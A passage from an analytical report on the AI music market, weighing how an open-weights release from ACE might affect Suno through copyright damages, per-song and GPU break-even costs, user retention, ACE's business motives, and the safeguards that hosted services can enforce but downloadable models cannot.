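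The second case covers 60,202 recordings, as PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports, against roughly 560 in the first. American law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work, with the maximum only for deliberate infringement:

60,202 × $750 = about $45 million

60,202 × $150,000 = about $9 billion

The upper figure matches the $9 billion that 中财网 reports the labels are seeking, and equals 30 years of Suno's revenue. Suno could easily survive paying the lower figure. The outcome will probably affect Suno's future more than any free model will.

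A ruling against Suno wouldn't necessarily help ACE. It could force Suno to raise its prices or withdraw features, which would make a free download more attractive. But if the court decided that training on recordings without permission is illegal, people would also ask what ACE trained its models on.

### What a song costs

ACE seems to have modelled its prices on Suno's. Its Creator plan costs 10 cents less than Suno Pro and includes the same 500 songs, so a subscriber who uses the full allowance pays about 2 cents a song on either plan.

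The main difference is in downloads. A Pro subscriber who downloads the monthly limit of 20 songs pays 50 cents for each. They can make 25 songs for every one they download, which is plenty for someone who wants only the best attempt. The limit is a much bigger problem for the café owner, who needs 137 songs of three and a half minutes to fill an eight-hour day. Downloading them would take nearly seven months on Pro and one month on ACE's plan.

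Making songs at home costs very little once the hardware is there. In M-A-P's test, YuE2 took 71 seconds per song on an RTX 4090, a card that draws up to 450 watts:

450 watts × 71 seconds = about 0.009 kilowatt-hours

At an assumed 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost 0.16 cents per song, about a twelfth of ACE's hosted price. Making 500 songs would cost 80 cents. The rest of the computer would add a little to the cost.

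For someone who has to buy a card, the break-even point is:

months = price of the card / (monthly fee − monthly electricity)

Card prices vary a lot. In early 2026, *ACE-Step v1.5 review* described a $400 card as enough for ACE-Step 1.5, though its price may have changed since. The RTX 4090 launched at $1,599 in 2022. The table assumes 500 songs a month and the same electricity use for both cards.

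| Card | Instead of ACE Creator or Suno Pro | Instead of Suno Premier |
|---|---|---|
| Already owned | Cheaper from the first month | Cheaper from the first month |
| $400 | About 3 years and 8 months | About 1 year and 2 months |
| $1,599 | Over 14 years | About 4 years and 7 months |

The number of songs hardly changes the payback time, because the plans charge a fixed monthly fee. Someone who made 50 songs a month would recover the $400 after about 41 months, compared with 44 for someone who made 500. Selling the card afterwards for half its price would cut the time roughly in half.

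Buying a graphics card to avoid a $10 subscription is therefore a poor deal for most people. Switching makes more sense for people who already own a card for games, and for Premier subscribers who don't need Suno's other features.

### Who might leave Suno

People who have a graphics card and want many songs would gain the most from a free downloadable model. Suno says it introduced the download limits to stop "bad actors" from exporting music in bulk. Some of these bulk exporters would probably be the first to switch, and Suno might be glad to lose them, even though they pay. Ordinary customers who want a lot of background music could leave for the same reason.

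Privacy is a weaker reason for most people, but it matters to professionals. A songwriter may not want to upload an unreleased song to a company's server. With a local model, the recording never has to leave their computer.

LoRAs are less of an advantage than they might seem, because Suno already let subscribers tune custom versions of its v5.5 model with their own audio, according to Suno's *Start making music for free*. But Suno has since retired v5.5, and it is unclear what happened to those versions. A LoRA would keep working as long as its owner kept the file and the model it was made for.

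Developers have a stronger reason to want the weights. ACE's founder, Guo Jing, told the Chinese business outlet LatePost (晚点) in July that other music companies don't offer an API, a connection through which one program can use another (祝, 2026, *AI 每天生产 1000 万首新歌，Spotify 等平台最终会消亡*). If so, a game studio can't easily build Suno into a game that writes music as people play, but it could use open weights. Suno would lose little current revenue from this, though it might lose a future market.

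The most serious threat to Suno probably comes from other websites that host the open version. If the licence allows commercial use, a company could run the model on rented servers and sell songs to people who have no graphics card. At an assumed $2 an hour for an A100, ten seconds of computing costs about half a cent. Developers already built online apps on ACE-Step v1. Such sites would make the open model nearly as convenient as Suno, and they could charge less than either Suno or ACE. That competition also gives ACE a reason to forbid commercial use.

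### Why most users would probably stay

Suno works on a phone and needs no setup. Running a model at home means installing the software, choosing a version that fits the graphics card and fixing whatever goes wrong. For someone who makes a birthday song twice a year, a free hosted plan is much easier, and both Suno and ACE already offer one.

Google added a feature to its Gemini chatbot that makes 30-second tracks with lyrics, which is more convenient than downloading a model. The Information argued that this should frighten Suno, but Suno's valuation still more than doubled between November 2025 and June 2026. The comparison with a downloadable model is imperfect because Gemini's tracks aren't full songs, but Gemini reaches far more people than model weights on Hugging Face.

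Suno also has an audience and is working on products that depend on its partners. Shulman describes plans for experiences built around individual artists, who could choose to take part and get paid. ACE couldn't easily offer this through a download, because it wouldn't know how often people used an artist's voice or style. Fans who want an approved song in a favourite singer's style would still need a service like Suno.

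Quality may also keep people there, since a lighter model could easily lose ACE's narrow lead over Suno v6. 硅星人 reports that ACEx, the company's music model as of October, takes about 30 seconds on an A100 to make a four-minute song. It is unclear whether ACEx and ACE Music v1 are the same model, but 量子位 got two songs in under a minute, which fits that time. ACE's own small model, ACE-Step 1.5, needs at most ten seconds on the same card, even with its planner on. If ACEx and ACE Music v1 are the same, ACE would have to cut the computation by at least two thirds to match ACE-Step 1.5.

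### What happened after ACE-Step 1.5

ACE-Step 1.5 is already a partial test of these arguments, because it has been free to download and use commercially since early 2026.

The model attracted interest. At the end of April, AIToolly's *ACE-Step UI* (2026) reported that a developer's new interface for it was on GitHub's trending list. The developer promoted the interface as a free, local and unlimited alternative to Suno.

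But a place on that list shows only that many developers noticed a project within a short time. There is no known count of people who regularly make songs with ACE-Step 1.5. A download count would be hard to interpret, since one person may download the same files many times and a single copy on a server can produce songs for thousands of people.

Suno raised more than $400 million in June at a valuation of $5.4 billion, up from $2.45 billion the previous November, according to Reuters' *AI music startup Suno raises funding at $5.4 billion valuation* (2026). This confirms that the $5.4 billion DoNews gave as Suno's funding is its valuation. The investors had had four months to see what ACE-Step 1.5 could do, and it evidently didn't deter them.

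Suno's app was still gaining users in the autumn, after the download limits took effect. It received 5,883 new ratings on the American App Store in one week in early November, according to *Suno Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, a page on the comparison site Tools.us.org. The average was 4.9 out of 5. Only 8 of 100 recent reviews complained about subscription costs or paywalls, though people who had already switched to another program may not have left a review.

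Suno might have grown even faster without free rivals, but nobody can measure that directly. Losing 100,000 subscribers at $150 a year each would cost Suno $15 million a year, or 5% of its revenue. Nothing known about the use of ACE-Step 1.5 suggests that so many people switched.

The planned open version could do better, especially if it includes the editable score. But most of Suno's customers would still have the same reasons to stay, so it probably wouldn't hurt Suno much in its first year. If it did, the most likely cause would be cheap websites built on the weights, which would pressure Suno to lower its prices.

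### Why ACE might give a model away

ACE earns most of its money from ACE Studio, which a free song generator wouldn't replace. *ACE Studio 2*, Walden's (2026) review for Sound On Sound, lists the basic edition at $497, or $16.58 a month, and the Pro edition at $660, or $22 a month. The software lets musicians adjust details of the singing, such as breathiness. Walden found that it could also generate a whole song from a prompt, but the singing came as finished audio, which can't be adjusted as finely as ACE's own voices.

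Guo told 祝 that good sound quality is no longer scarce, because everyone can now get it with one click, and that serious musicians need control to make something distinctive. If he is right, ACE can give away basic song generation and still charge for the tools around it. This would also put pressure on Suno, which depends more on selling the songs themselves.

A free model could also bring ACE attention. Guo said that AI products don't grow naturally, so the company has to advertise, pay influencers and work on its search ranking. An open release would reach developers and hobbyists for little more than the cost of preparing it. ACE could also use some of the improvements volunteers make.

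Guo said that ACE's revenue multiplied in the four or five months after the company added its music model in December 2025, reaching almost $2 million a month. ACE-Step 1.5, its last big open release, came out early in that period and didn't stop the growth, though it may not have caused any of it.

Revenue growth has since slowed. In July ACE had 50,000 to 60,000 paying users and almost $2 million in monthly revenue. By October it had nearly twice as many paying users but about the same revenue. If both counts are right, the average customer's monthly payment fell from about $35 to $20, perhaps because more people chose cheaper plans. A free release could help ACE find new customers for its expensive plans.

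A free download might also let ACE keep its prices high. The company once removed a very cheap plan, and Guo recalled that people complained but revenue rose. ACE could offer the download to people who won't pay, instead of bringing that plan back.

ACE would lose some hosted sales, but the heaviest users are probably its least profitable. Thirty seconds on an A100 costs about 1.7 cents at $2 an hour. If ACE Music v1 takes that long to generate a song, a subscriber who made all 500 songs would cost ACE about $8.30 of the $9.90 they paid, before other expenses. ACE Studio is far more profitable.

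硅星人 also reports that ACE's cost per song is about a fifth of Suno v5.5's. This is hard to believe if both companies pay $2 an hour in rental, because Suno's cost would be about 8 cents a song, and making 7 million songs a day would cost more than $200 million a year, about 70% of its revenue. Either ACE's estimate of Suno's costs is too high, or both companies pay much less than that hourly price.

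#### The editing histories

Losing data is a bigger problem for ACE, because people who run the open version at home wouldn't send any back. Guo said that the most important thing in the long run is to have users whose choices improve the model, and that ACE could even accept losing money on them.

ACE can accept this because its best data comes from elsewhere, the three million editing histories from ACE Studio. It also has about 500,000 preference pairs, in which users chose between two songs generated from the same request. ACE filters these by signs of interest, such as how long people listened and whether they published the song.

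Publishing the weights would give rivals one finished model but not these records. Rivals could train their own models to imitate it, but ACE could use newer records to build a better one. Keeping the full version of ACE Music v1 private would protect ACE further.

Guo also said in July that ACE has to train its own models because music has no mature open-source ones, even though ACE had released ACE-Step 1.5 five months earlier. He may have meant only other companies' models. If he meant ACE's as well, he presumably didn't consider ACE-Step 1.5 a serious competitor to what ACE sells, which would make it easier to give away.

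These reasons are inferences from how ACE earns its money. The company may have others, such as wanting to hire researchers who prefer to publish their work.

### Weights that ACE could not recall

Constantin (2026) reports in *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue* that Suno retired all its earlier models when it launched v6, as it had agreed to do in the Warner settlement. It could do this because it controlled every copy. People kept their songs but could no longer make new ones with the old models.

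ACE could not make the same promise about an open model. It could remove the files from its own pages, but anyone who had downloaded them could keep using and sharing them. If a label later showed that ACE had trained the model on the label's recordings without permission, deleting the official copy would achieve little, and a settlement that depended on withdrawing the model might be impossible.

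Companies that built the model into their products would also face the risk. Developers using a hosted service could switch when the provider replaced the model, but those with a local copy would have to decide whether to keep using it, probably without knowing much about the training data.

Open weights would also make it easier for rights holders to look for evidence. They could generate thousands of songs without paying or breaking a website's rules, and search them for passages from their own recordings. They could examine the model's internal features too. This should make ACE careful about what it releases, and may be one reason to train a separate small model on cleaner data instead of compressing the hosted one.

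ACE has more to lose than it did in 2025. About 90% of its revenue now comes from outside China, according to 网易, so a ruling in America or Europe could affect most of its business. Guo told 祝 that Sony and Riot Games were among more than 2,000 organisations that had asked about ACE's plans for teams. A dispute over training data could deter such organisations.

### Safeguards that a download cannot enforce

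Suno checks uploaded audio and lyrics for unauthorised use. It has also committed to watermarking, which hides a signal in the sound to show where a song came from, and to fingerprinting, which recognises existing recordings. A company can enforce measures like these on its own servers, but people who run a model at home can change the code.

| Safeguard | Hosted service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
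| Checking uploads and lyrics | Happens before the model makes a song | Users can remove the check |
| Blocking imitations of a singer | The company can update its filters | Users can train a LoRA on the singer's voice |
| Watermarking | The server marks every song | Users can skip the step if it is separate from the model |
| Limiting bulk production | The company can cap downloads | No limit beyond the hardware |
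| Stopping a repeat offender | The company can close the account | No account to close |

Hosted safeguards can fail too. *Elvis & Eminem v. Suno* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes new lawsuits that Suno faced in November over the music of Elvis Presley and Eminem. The Elvis complaint alleges that Suno unlawfully copied his voice. If that is true, Suno could at least change its filters for everyone at once. ACE could publish an improved version of its model, but people who wanted to imitate Elvis could keep the old one.

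ACE could still make misuse harder. It could leave out the part of the system that copies a voice from a recording, or train the network that produces the final audio to add a watermark by itself. A skilled user might remove that watermark by retraining the network, but most wouldn't bother. Streaming services can also check uploaded songs, whichever model made them.
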